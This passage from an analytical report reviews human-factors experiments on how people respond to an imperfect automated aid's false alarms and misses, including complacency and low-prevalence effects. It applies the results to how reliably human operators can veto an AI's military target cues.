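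|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% | 50 |
| Criterion rises by 0.5 | 89% | 40% | 65 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.75 | 65% | 35% | 50 |

The higher criterion prevents more wrongful shots but loses more targets. The lower sensitivity makes both rates worse, but the operator still refuses 50 cues in 100, so a commander who only counted refusals would not notice. An experimenter needs both rates to tell the two changes apart. To compare false alarms with misses fairly, the experimenter also needs machines that are equally sensitive and differ only in their criterion. Otherwise, people may respond differently because one machine is less sensitive.

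### Drones and gauges

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), one of the early tests, tracked the eyes of four groups as they flew a simulated drone and watched the ground. Three groups had an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems, and the fourth had none. One aid was perfect, and the other two were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Misses drew people's eyes away from the ground, and false alarms made them slower to look at the system gauges after an alert. Both results fit Meyer's theory. But Dixon and colleagues noted that frequent false alarms had also drawn people's eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, which the theory predicts only for misses.

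*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) found a similar pattern. Pilots steered a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets on the way and monitored four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. A higher miss rate changed only reliance, while a higher false-alarm rate seemed to change both responses. The evidence was weak because people in these early studies typically met only two or three errors of a given kind, and the measures of performance on the other tasks were too coarse to settle the question.

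Dixon and colleagues designed their gauge experiment to fix these problems. One group's aid made 32 misses in 80 trials, another's made 32 false alarms, a third group had a perfect aid, and a fourth had no aid. The two faulty aids were equally sensitive and had opposite criteria, so the comparison between them is fair.

| Aid | Students' d' | Seconds to report a real failure after a correct alert |
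|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (no alert) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.69 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed some failures but never gave a false alarm responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms slowed responses by more than a second and also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the voice was silent. They kept checking it anyway, and they tracked the drifting ball worse than students with a perfect aid, even on trials with no failure and no alert.

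False alarms mainly reduced the students' sensitivity. Their d' was significantly lower with false alarms than with misses, while their criterion did not differ significantly between groups. With about eight students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest shift in criterion. The catch rate of 65% and wrongful veto rate of 7% give a d' of about 1.9 after an alert, well below the 3.03 of students who had no aid. An unaided student with no bias towards either answer would have rejected about 93% of the non-failures. The false alarms made students slower and worse at recognising a wrong alert, but not too suspicious to accept a correct one.

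An extra 1.3 seconds of checking may let a target escape when a weapon needs a person's consent to fire, but under override, where the weapon fires unless a person stops it, the delay can use up the time left for a veto.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms affect reliance because people notice them more than misses. A patrol that drives up to a marked lorry and finds drainpipes learns of the error at once, whereas nobody may ever learn about a launcher the AI missed. Maltz and Shinar made a similar point in 2003, in work on how people search for cued targets. After enough visible errors, people may decide that the machine is generally unreliable and stop distinguishing between its cues and its silence. Alternatively, the spoken alerts themselves may have disrupted the work, since the false-alarm aid gave them on 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid on eight.

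### When a machine makes both kinds of error

Most real detectors produce both false alarms and misses. A visual scanning experiment published in 2014 tested whether the asymmetry holds when an aid makes both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Two seconds before each grid, a simulated aid showed a red signal for "target" or a green one for "no target". For half of the students, the aid had an NPV of 0.9 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. For the rest, the PPV was 0.9 and the NPV varied.

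Each student also did the task without the aid, which made it possible to measure how far a cue moved the student's criterion. When the PPV was 0.95, students demanded more evidence for a target after a green signal, as they should. When it was 0.75, the green signal barely changed their criterion, though it was right just as often. Raising the NPV had no reliable effect on how they treated red signals. So false alarms again reduced responses to both signals, while misses reduced only the response to green ones. The greater visibility of false alarms cannot easily explain this, because the aid displayed a signal on every trial and the students learned afterwards whether their answer was right. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment cannot rule out a small effect of NPV on compliance.

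The experiment measured criterion and sensitivity separately, so it also showed how little the weaker aids helped. Students with some practice reached a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 without cues and 1.5 with them, while the aid alone reached 1.93.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no such damage to reliance. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system judged the quality of each container. Its hit rate was always 80% and its false-alarm rate 40%. The researchers changed only the base rate of bad containers, which produced PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. In the three groups where at least half of the alarms were false, every student trusted the system's silence in the final block, even when nine alarms in ten were false. Students distrusted silence only where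 the NPV was low. People can therefore adjust their response to alarms separately from their response to silence, at least when they are told exactly how often each signal is right, as these students were.

### Real alarms that airport screeners ignored

Airport screeners do a job much like reviewing target cues. Software puts red frames around possible explosives in X-ray images, and in some countries the screeners decide whether a framed bag needs a search. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on a simulated version of this task, in which they also had to look for guns and knives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre that ran the study, describes the three simulated aids. The d' values in the table are calculated from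 the aids' hit and false-alarm rates.

| Simulated aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | PPV | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The machine with the 20% false-alarm rate found 86% of the explosives, but screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Bare explosives lack the wires, battery and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. As a result, screeners using the machine found fewer bare explosives than the machine would have found alone.

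Whether screeners followed an alarm depended mainly on how often the aid's alarms were right (its PPV), and much less on how good the detector was in general. The first two aids had the same sensitivity, but screeners followed far more alarms from the one with the higher PPV. The first and third had the same PPV but very different sensitivities, and screeners followed about the same share of alarms from each.

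The share of alarms that screeners follow can change even if their criterion does not. Suppose a screener always accepts 60% of right alarms and 15% of wrong ones. This screener follows 28.5% of all alarms at a PPV of 0.3 and 37.5% at a PPV of 0.5, only because more of the alarms are right. That accounts for nearly half of a rise from 28% to 48%. The screeners' own false-alarm rate is a better clue to whether their criterion changed, and it was about the same with all three aids. To keep it the same with the aid that gave four times as many false alarms, they must have rejected a larger share of them. A higher criterion would make them reject more wrong alarms and also ignore many right ones.

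CASRA reports that the screeners followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they could still tell some of them apart. General distrust affected their decisions more on bare explosives, where they could see little for themselves. At a PPV of 0.3, a screener with no useful evidence should still order a search if missing a bomb is more than 2.3 times as bad as searching an innocent bag. It obviously is, so ignoring half of these alarms was a mistake. The researchers recommend telling screeners to send every alarmed bag for a search when the PPV is below 0.5.

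In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students had only their general trust or distrust of the alarms to go on, because they could not inspect the containers. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring the alarms earned the most points when fewer than half of them were right, and it freed time for a second task. But because students could not tell right alarms from wrong ones, each student's catch rate and wrongful veto rate had to be the same, apart from luck.

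When most cues are wrong, most refusals will be correct even if the operator refuses at random. If 30 cues in 100 are right and an operator randomly refuses half of all cues, the operator will on average stop 35 wrongful shots and lose 15 real targets, so 70% of the refusals will be correct. If 90 cues in 100 were right, only 10% of random refusals would be correct. A rise in refusals after a run of false alarms is therefore not evidence that people have become better at catching errors.

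False alarms need not ruin people's judgement when they can check the evidence for themselves. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let people check each alarm against the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. The benefit remained when checking took more work, although adding another task did change how people responded. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that analysed 99 airport screeners, also supports this. The screeners worked with a simulated aid that was right in 48 of its 80 alarms, and they followed right alarms far more often than wrong ones. They were looking for complete bombs, which trained screeners recognise well, and they found 90 to 93% of them although the aid marked only 75%.

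### Tanks, houses and false marks

In an experiment for the US Army, people seemed to accept more wrong cues after many false alarms, whereas the cry-wolf effect predicts that they would refuse more cues. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) analysed results from 140 people (83 students and 57 online workers). They searched pictures of grassland for tanks, clicking on each one they found, while a simulated augmented-reality system placed a tank icon above some objects. The system left some tanks unmarked for one group, and for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Its reliability varied from 25% to 100%, and everyone also searched without any icons.

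Even when the system failed to mark three tanks in four, people found as many as they did without help. But a fairly small number of false marks made people miss more tanks than they would have missed unaided, especially distant ones. People who saw false marks were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose system missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

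In the false-mark group every tank had an icon, so missing a tank meant failing to accept a correct cue, and clicking on a marked house meant accepting a wrong one. If people did more of both, their wrongful veto rate rose while their catch rate fell. A change in criterion alone can't cause that, so it would mean that false marks had lowered their sensitivity.

The design makes this conclusion less certain. Each set of pictures contained 36 tanks and marked houses in total, so sets with more marked houses had fewer tanks. At 25% reliability, there were nine tanks and 27 marked houses. Monfort and colleagues counted a person's false alarms by checking whether each click landed on a tank, and that figure depends on how many tanks there are. Someone who always clicks on 90% of tanks and 10% of marked houses would be wrong on about 2% of clicks at 85% reliability and on a quarter of clicks at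 25% reliability, despite catching 90% of tanks in both cases.

The missed tanks are stronger evidence, because the researchers scored them tank by tank. But people also tend to overlook more targets when targets are rare, which may reflect a stricter criterion for reporting one. The researchers did not calculate sensitivity (d') or criterion, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. It does show that false marks can make people perform worse than they would with no aid, an effect that leaving tanks unmarked never had.

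People did not seem to notice the difference, as they reported similar trust in the system for both kinds of error. Screeners tested by Huegli and colleagues also rated their trust at about 3 out of 7 regardless of the kind of wrong alarm, even where their performance differed. A commander who asks operators whether they trust a targeting system will therefore learn little about which errors the operators fail to catch.

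### Clutter, lost effort and low stakes

One explanation for the tank results is that an icon draws the eye whether or not it marks a tank, so many false icons spread a person's attention over the whole picture. Huegli and colleagues found direct evidence of such distraction in X-ray screening. In some of their images, a frame for suspected explosives marked a harmless object while a knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who saw such frames missed more knives than those who did not, by about eight percentage points. A false mark on a lorry might similarly keep an operator from noticing the ambulance behind it.

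Visual clutter can't explain every case, because Dixon and colleagues used a voice, which put nothing on the screen. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices a simulated aid that showed a red or green signal for the whole bag without marking a location. In each block of 60 images, the aid made eight false alarms and one miss. The novices performed worse overall with the aid than without it, even though it was 85% accurate. The experiment included no aid whose errors were mostly misses, so it does not show that the false alarms caused the worse performance.

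Monfort and colleagues favour a second explanation, that people gave up. People spent less time on each picture as the number of false marks rose, but more time as the number of unmarked tanks rose. Those with more unmarked tanks also reported that the work drained them more, and their extra effort may be why they still found the tanks. Part of the difference in time could come from the clicking itself, because at 25% reliability the false-mark group had an average of one tank per picture to click on and the other group had four.

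Reduced effort would also explain why people accepted more wrong cues. A tired or irritated person may click on whatever has an icon or skip the hard cases, and either habit lowers sensitivity. In the gauge experiment, false alarms led students to spend more time on each alert instead of less. Those students could earn performance bonuses, whereas the people who searched for tanks received course credit or $3.

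False alarms may change people's responses less when little is at stake. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students did a simulated mining task, with an alarm that told them to look at a cart in a hidden window. The four simulated aids all had a d' of 2.32, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alarms with every aid. Looking at the cart took a few seconds away from drilling, which earned three points a second, while a full cart earned 100 points. The researchers concluded that false alarms had no effect because students lost almost nothing by responding to them. The study measured only whether students looked, so it doesn't show how often they caught errors.

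When little is at stake, people may therefore keep checking alarms, however many are false, if each check is quick and easy. But they may stop trying if they have to search carefully for a distant tank and nobody rewards the effort. Soldiers have far better reasons to persist than students do. Monfort and colleagues accept this but argue that even motivated soldiers will eventually lose concentration on a long watch, and sooner if false marks make the task harder. Their experiment lasted a little over half an hour, so it could not test that claim.

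### Are false alarms really worse than misses?

The clearest contrary result comes from Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), in which student pilots in a simulated cockpit tried to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, 12 pilots had a simulated alert that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. In the second, 12 others had one that made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with more false alarms were much better at spotting conflicts, with a d' of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also kept the cursor closer to its target.

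Meyer's theory predicts the better steering, because pilots who trust the alert when it is silent can attend to their other work. The jump in sensitivity is harder to explain. The second alert was slightly more sensitive than the first, with a d' of 1.54 instead of 1.33 in its simplest form, but that difference is too small to account for the jump. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots in the second experiment sometimes waited longer before answering, by which time the aircraft were closer and their paths were easier to judge. They admit that much of the improvement remains unexplained. The two experiments used different pilots, so differences between the groups could also account for some of the gap.

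Waiting helps only if the evidence improves with time. An operator who suspects that a vehicle is a school bus may see its markings as it turns. But if the AI has cued a building from a single satellite image, studying that image for another ten seconds will add little.

Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, also cast doubt on a general rule that false alarms harm performance more than misses. In their simulated baggage task, people worked alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses, and a points system encouraged them to be cautious, neutral or liberal about reporting a target. People reported targets faster when the aid was prone to misses, but neither accuracy nor overall response times showed that false alarms were more harmful.

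Much of the disagreement may come from how many of the cues were false. In the cockpit experiments, the shift towards false alarms lowered the PPV of the basic alert only from 0.78 to 0.72, while its NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82, so pilots had only slightly less reason to believe an alert and more reason to trust its absence. The experiments in which false alarms did the most harm had much lower PPVs: 0.56 for the gauges, 0.3 for the baggage aid that screeners distrusted most, and as low as 0.25 for the tanks. Differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern, since no single experiment compared false alarms with misses across that whole range of PPVs.

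PPVs can be even lower where targets are rare. CASRA estimates that only one or two bags in 100 at a checkpoint contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated to test the staff. At that base rate, the machine with the 86% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate would have a PPV of 4 to 8%. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their favourable result to systems with a PPV well below 0.5, which would include the AI searching for launchers in the town, with its PPV of 0.32.

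## Does a more reliable cue make the veto weaker?

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rational operator with a d' of 1.5 catches 77% of wrong cues when half the cues are right, but only 1% when 99% are right. If real people respond the same way, each improvement in the AI will weaken the veto. But people get bored, seldom know what share of cues are right, and often do a bad job of combining the machine's evidence with their own.

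Most experiments on the subject vary an aid's overall *reliability*, the share of all its judgements that are right, including its silences.

### A threshold near 70%

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid and could always see the raw evidence. They gave most comparisons a score of 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if it did neither. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

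Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had to decide whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, in standard deviations. Their line was

gain from the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

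The predicted effect is a gain of about one standard deviation at 80% reliability, a gain of a third of a standard deviation at 70%, and a loss of more than a third at 60%. The predicted effect is zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval for that point runs from 39 to 72%, and reliability explained only a quarter of the variation between comparisons.

The threshold also depends heavily on one research group. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from Dixon and his colleagues, whose drone and gauge experiments the previous section described. Without those two studies, the data contain no point at which aids start to make performance worse. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. One that was right 67% of the time improved visual search by about three standard deviations, while one that was right 64% of the time worsened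 drone pilots' performance. Rein and colleagues warned that the effect of reliability may differ between tasks, and between people doing one job and people doing several.

A single reliability figure can also mislead because it includes easy cases in which the system correctly gives no cue. The aircraft software's reliability was above 65% when Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and below 65% when they counted none. Likewise, the reliability of the AI in the town falls from 90% to 31% if we leave out the 855 ordinary lorries that it correctly ignores. PPV is a more natural measure for someone who reviews cues, but Rein and colleagues found no clear relation between PPV and the gain from an aid either.

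In theory, there should be no reliability threshold below which an aid makes decisions worse, because an ideal user can ignore a poor aid. An aid does harm only if people give it too much weight or lose time and attention to it. Wickens and Colcombe noted that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Complacency

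Psychologists use the term *complacency* for monitoring a machine too little because of an unjustified assumption that it is working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured its effect with a simple flight simulation. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a scripted system monitored four meters and corrected the malfunctions it detected. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The system always detected 14 of them for some people and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

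People whose system varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer, although the average reliability was the same in both groups, so constancy seemed to cause the complacency. The level of reliability made no detectable difference. Among people with a constant system, those whose system missed two malfunctions in each block did about as well as those whose system missed seven. However, with only about six people at each constant level, the experiment could have overlooked a moderate difference.

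Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in 40 people, with the gap appearing after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. An operator who reviews cues while also answering the radio and tracking friendly units is therefore at more risk of missing errors than one who only reviews cues.

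These experiments tested how people responded when the machine gave no alert. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and nothing drew attention to the faulty meter. A wrong target cue instead directs the operator to the object in question. The results show that people can stop watching a system whose reliability stays constant, but they do not measure how many wrong cues people would refuse.

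Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, provides evidence about cues. Combining results from earlier experiments, Schuler found that as PPV rose, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer of them. The catch rate therefore depends on how often people check:

catch rate = share of wrong cues checked × share of those that the person recognises as wrong

An operator who recognises 77% of the errors they examine will catch 62% of wrong cues if they check 80% of them, but only 15% if they check 20%. In Schuler's experiments, people moved towards the level of checking Schuler had calculated was best, so some of what looks like complacency may be a sensible use of time.

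A more reliable aid does not always weaken a person's ability to reject its errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people who used a more reliable aid decided faster and accepted more of its correct advice, but rejected just as large a share of its wrong advice. Their wrongful veto rate fell, but their catch rate did not. The researchers had expected people to accept more wrong advice, as in earlier studies. The result is an average over versions of the aid that explained their advice to different degrees, so it may not hold for an aid that explains nothing.

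### The first failure

People often respond worse to the first failure of an aid that has always worked than to later ones. Psychologists call this the *first-failure effect*. Even a rational person would show it. Suppose an operator starts with no idea how often the cues are right and then sees 100 correct cues in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from experience, gives the chance that the next cue is wrong:

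(errors seen + 1) ÷ (cues seen + 2) = 1 ÷ 102

With a d' of 1.5, and if approving a wrong cue is as bad as vetoing a correct one, this operator's best cutoff catches only about 1% of wrong cues. Suppose the unit then moves to a region where farmers use lorries that resemble missile launchers, and the PPV drops to 0.5. The best cutoff would now catch 77% of wrong cues, but the operator will keep using the old one and catch about 1%. If the operator discovers one wrong cue but assumes that conditions haven't changed, the estimated chance of a wrong cue rises only to 2 in 103, and the matching catch rate to about 3%. An operator who knew about the new lorries could discard the old record at once.

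Habits formed with an aid of constant reliability can also persist after it is switched off. In the last 20 minutes of their experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues turned off the monitoring system without warning. People who had worked with a system of constant reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people whose system had varied in reliability.

A related trade-off appears when automation takes over more of the work. In experiments, people generally perform better with stronger automation than with weaker automation while it works, but worse when it breaks down. Psychologists call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls further. The drop in performance seems to be greatest when a machine goes from analysing a situation to choosing an action, which in a weapon is the step from a target cue to a fire cue. An operator who only approves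 the machine's choice, instead of choosing an action, may stop thinking about the situation. Few experiments test this step, however, and those that do usually measure whether people can take over after a complete breakdown, which is harder than refusing one bad recommendation.

### When errors become rare

As an AI improves, its wrong cues become rarer, and people often miss rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as large a share of the targets (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it also appears in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In one game, players searching for illegal items found 92% of those that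 appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

A person with a veto is looking for wrong cues. If the PPV rises from 0.5 to 0.99, wrong cues fall from 50% of all cues to 1%, the same change as in the baggage experiment. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and end their searches sooner. A reviewer who behaved this way would, like the rational operator, refuse fewer wrong cues and fewer right ones.

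But people also miss rare targets for reasons that aren't rational. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause, a habit of pressing the "absent" button before finishing the search. An operator who has pressed "approve" 99 times may press it the hundredth time before noticing the red cross on the vehicle's roof. Both causes lower the operator's sensitivity, so the operator can miss errors that a rational operator would have caught.

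An operator reviewing a cue is less likely than someone searching a bag to miss an error by ending the search too soon, because the AI has already marked where to look. Wandering attention and habitual approval should still affect cue review, because neither depends on having to find the object. It is uncertain how strongly they do so when cues are wrong once in 100 times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no harm from making failures rarer, but even their more reliable system missed one malfunction in eight.

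### When a better AI leads to more wrongful shots

When a more reliable AI weakens the veto, wrongful shots may fall or rise. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 cues at a PPV of 0.9 and catches 60% of the 100 wrong ones, which leaves 40 wrongful shots. If the PPV rises to 0.95 and the operator stops checking, all 50 wrong cues lead to wrongful shots.

In general, for the same number of cues, an improvement followed by a complete loss of checking increases wrongful shots if

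old catch rate > 1 − (new number of wrong cues ÷ old number of wrong cues)

If the operator stops checking once the cue improves, halving the cue's errors lets more of them through when the operator used to catch more than half. Cutting errors by 90% has this effect only if the operator used to catch more than 90%. The danger is greatest when a modest improvement leads a good operator to stop checking, for example because a commander cuts the review time after a software update.

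### How far people fall short of the ideal

When people do look at the evidence, studies usually find that they give a good aid too little weight. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. But Bartlett and McCarley noted that in recent studies, people with an aid had fallen well short of the best sensitivity they could have reached. McCarley (2020) used an aid with a sensitivity (d') of 3 that also reported its confidence in each judgement. The human-machine pairs did little better than the least efficient model he compared them with, and used their combined evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

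Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured how far people move their criterion. Eighty students in Tel Aviv used the length of a bar to classify simulated products as faulty or intact. Half the products were faulty, and either kind of mistake lost them ten points. Without an aid, the students had a d' of about 1.8. Each then worked with either a weak aid or a strong one, and half the students learned after each decision whether it had been right.

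The best shifts and ideal results in the table come from the model in the section on rational refusal, assuming the aid's errors were independent of the students'.

| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Aid's own d' | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| Best shift in criterion after a "faulty" cue | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Students' shift without feedback | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Students' shift with feedback | 0.6 | 1.1 |
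| d' of an ideal user with the aid | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Students' d' with the aid, without feedback | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Students' d' with the aid, with feedback | 1.6 | 2.5 |

With the weak aid, the students moved their criterion by about the right amount or slightly too far. With the strong aid, they moved it in the right direction but not far enough, especially without feedback. If they judged the bars as well with the aid as they did alone, then with a shift of 0.8 they would have vetoed 54% of the strong aid's wrong cues, compared with 37% for an ideal user. But they would also have vetoed 4.5% of its right cues instead of 1.7%, and so made about 87 mistakes per 1,000 cues instead of 78.

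The size of the shift explains only part of the shortfall. Students without feedback could have reached a d' of about 2.7 with the strong aid, given their average shifts after both kinds of signal, but they reached only 2.0. With the weak aid, they did worse than they had alone, even though their average shift was close to the best one. Perhaps they changed their cutoff from one trial to the next, or looked less carefully once the aid had given an answer. Either would let through more wrong cues than the 54% figure suggests.

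Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that the students should have ignored the weak aid and done the task alone. That advice suits people who use an aid badly, but an ideal user would have done better with the aid, because even a poor second opinion adds information if its errors are independent of the user's own. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate. On this view, people feel obliged both to take some of an assistant's advice and to contribute something themselves, regardless of how good the assistant is.

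The students refused too many of the strong aid's cues, while the monitors in the complacency experiments checked too little. Workload may explain the difference. The students had one task and could see the evidence on every trial, but the monitors had two other tasks as well. An armed force that tests its operators on cue review alone might therefore conclude that they distrust the AI, and then find that the same people approve nearly everything during an operation.

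### Do people know how reliable their aid is?

To use the best criterion, an operator must know roughly how often the cues are right. Experiments suggest that people often underestimate imperfect aids. In research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when it was always 75% reliable. The groups that heard 60% or 75% underestimated it, and the group that heard 90% came closer to the truth. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so errors influence them more than successes do. Underestimating an aid can make it less useful. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who thought a face-matching algorithm was more accurate than they were themselves tended to gain more from using it, though the correlation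 was only 0.27.

However, better estimates of an aid's reliability need not lead to better vetoes, since an operator may know that one cue in ten is wrong without knowing which one. Merritt and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates as an aid changed were better at spotting its failures.

In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students sorted shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time, each represented by its own avatar. The better aid helped mainly with difficult shapes. When a second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability affected performance less, and it mattered more whether each piece of advice was right. The researchers excluded four students from the first experiment, judging them disengaged because they got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was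 wrong. Automation bias, or a reasonable decision to follow an aid that is usually right, could also explain those scores, so the remaining results may understate how often people accept wrong advice.

US Army aviators used simulated automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The 17 aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to the automation. The researchers suggest that both levels of reliability may have seemed good enough to a busy person. But each trial lasted only five minutes, which gave the aviators little time to notice a difference, and with only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The study recorded when the aviators switched the automation on, so it does not show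 how many of its errors they caught.

The aviators' ratings of their trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. If the same holds for target cues, operators will approve more of them in the busiest hours of a battle, whatever the PPV.

People might also recognise which of two aids is better without knowing how often either is right. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and examines both as people gain experience with an aid and as its errors become more or less obvious. Weapons operators are unusually badly placed to learn either skill, because nobody may ever find out whether a refused cue pointed to a real target, and an approved strike may destroy the evidence.

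Small changes in reliability are hard to detect even with perfect feedback. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses reports from 60 people using an aid whose reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell unannounced by five or ten percentage points. A drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 judgements from 10 to 15, but an unchanged aid will make 13 or more errors about a fifth of the time. The problem is worse for a very good AI. If its PPV falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the number of wrong cues doubles, but an operator who reviews 100 cues will see on average two errors instead of one.

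## What happens when people search for and identify military targets with an imperfect aid?

Apart from the tank searchers tested by Monfort and colleagues, few people in the experiments described so far were looking for anything like a military target. Other researchers, many from the US Army, have run experiments involving camouflaged soldiers, strangers approaching a checkpoint and live rifles. Some of their aids gave *location cues*, which direct a person to a possible target, and others gave *identity cues*, which classify an object the person is already looking at. The researchers controlled when the aids made mistakes, so they knew which cues were wrong.

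As in the experiments on false alarms, people who refuse more cues may be singling out the incorrect ones, or they may just be less willing to fire at anything.

### Attentional tunnelling

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in terrain viewed from a simulated drone and to match the landscape to a map. Half steered through the terrain themselves. Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected targets, which were more important. Psychologists use the term *attentional tunnelling* for concentrating so hard on one thing that you overlook others in plain view.

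More reliable cues made the tunnelling worse. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a dissertation on the same features, Yeh (2000) reports that people found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. A likely reason is that people who doubt a cue look around more. Neither a more realistic scene nor steering the flight directly changed how much people trusted the display. But steering took up more of their attention, which affected their performance when the cues were unreliable.

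Tunnelling can also keep an operator from vetoing a fire cue when they should. In the earlier example of a launcher beside a school bus, an operator who kept looking at the launcher might not see the bus and would then have no reason to refuse. Yeh and Wickens measured whether people found targets, not whether they refused cues, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

The display may also affect how strongly a cue holds a person's attention. An augmented-reality headset draws the cue over the real scene, so the wearer doesn't have to keep glancing down at a tablet but has more clutter in view. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) weighed these two drawbacks against each other in *Head Up versus Head Down*. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment by Yeh and others in which soldiers received cues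 that were 85% reliable, either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target.

### Searchers who followed wrong arrows

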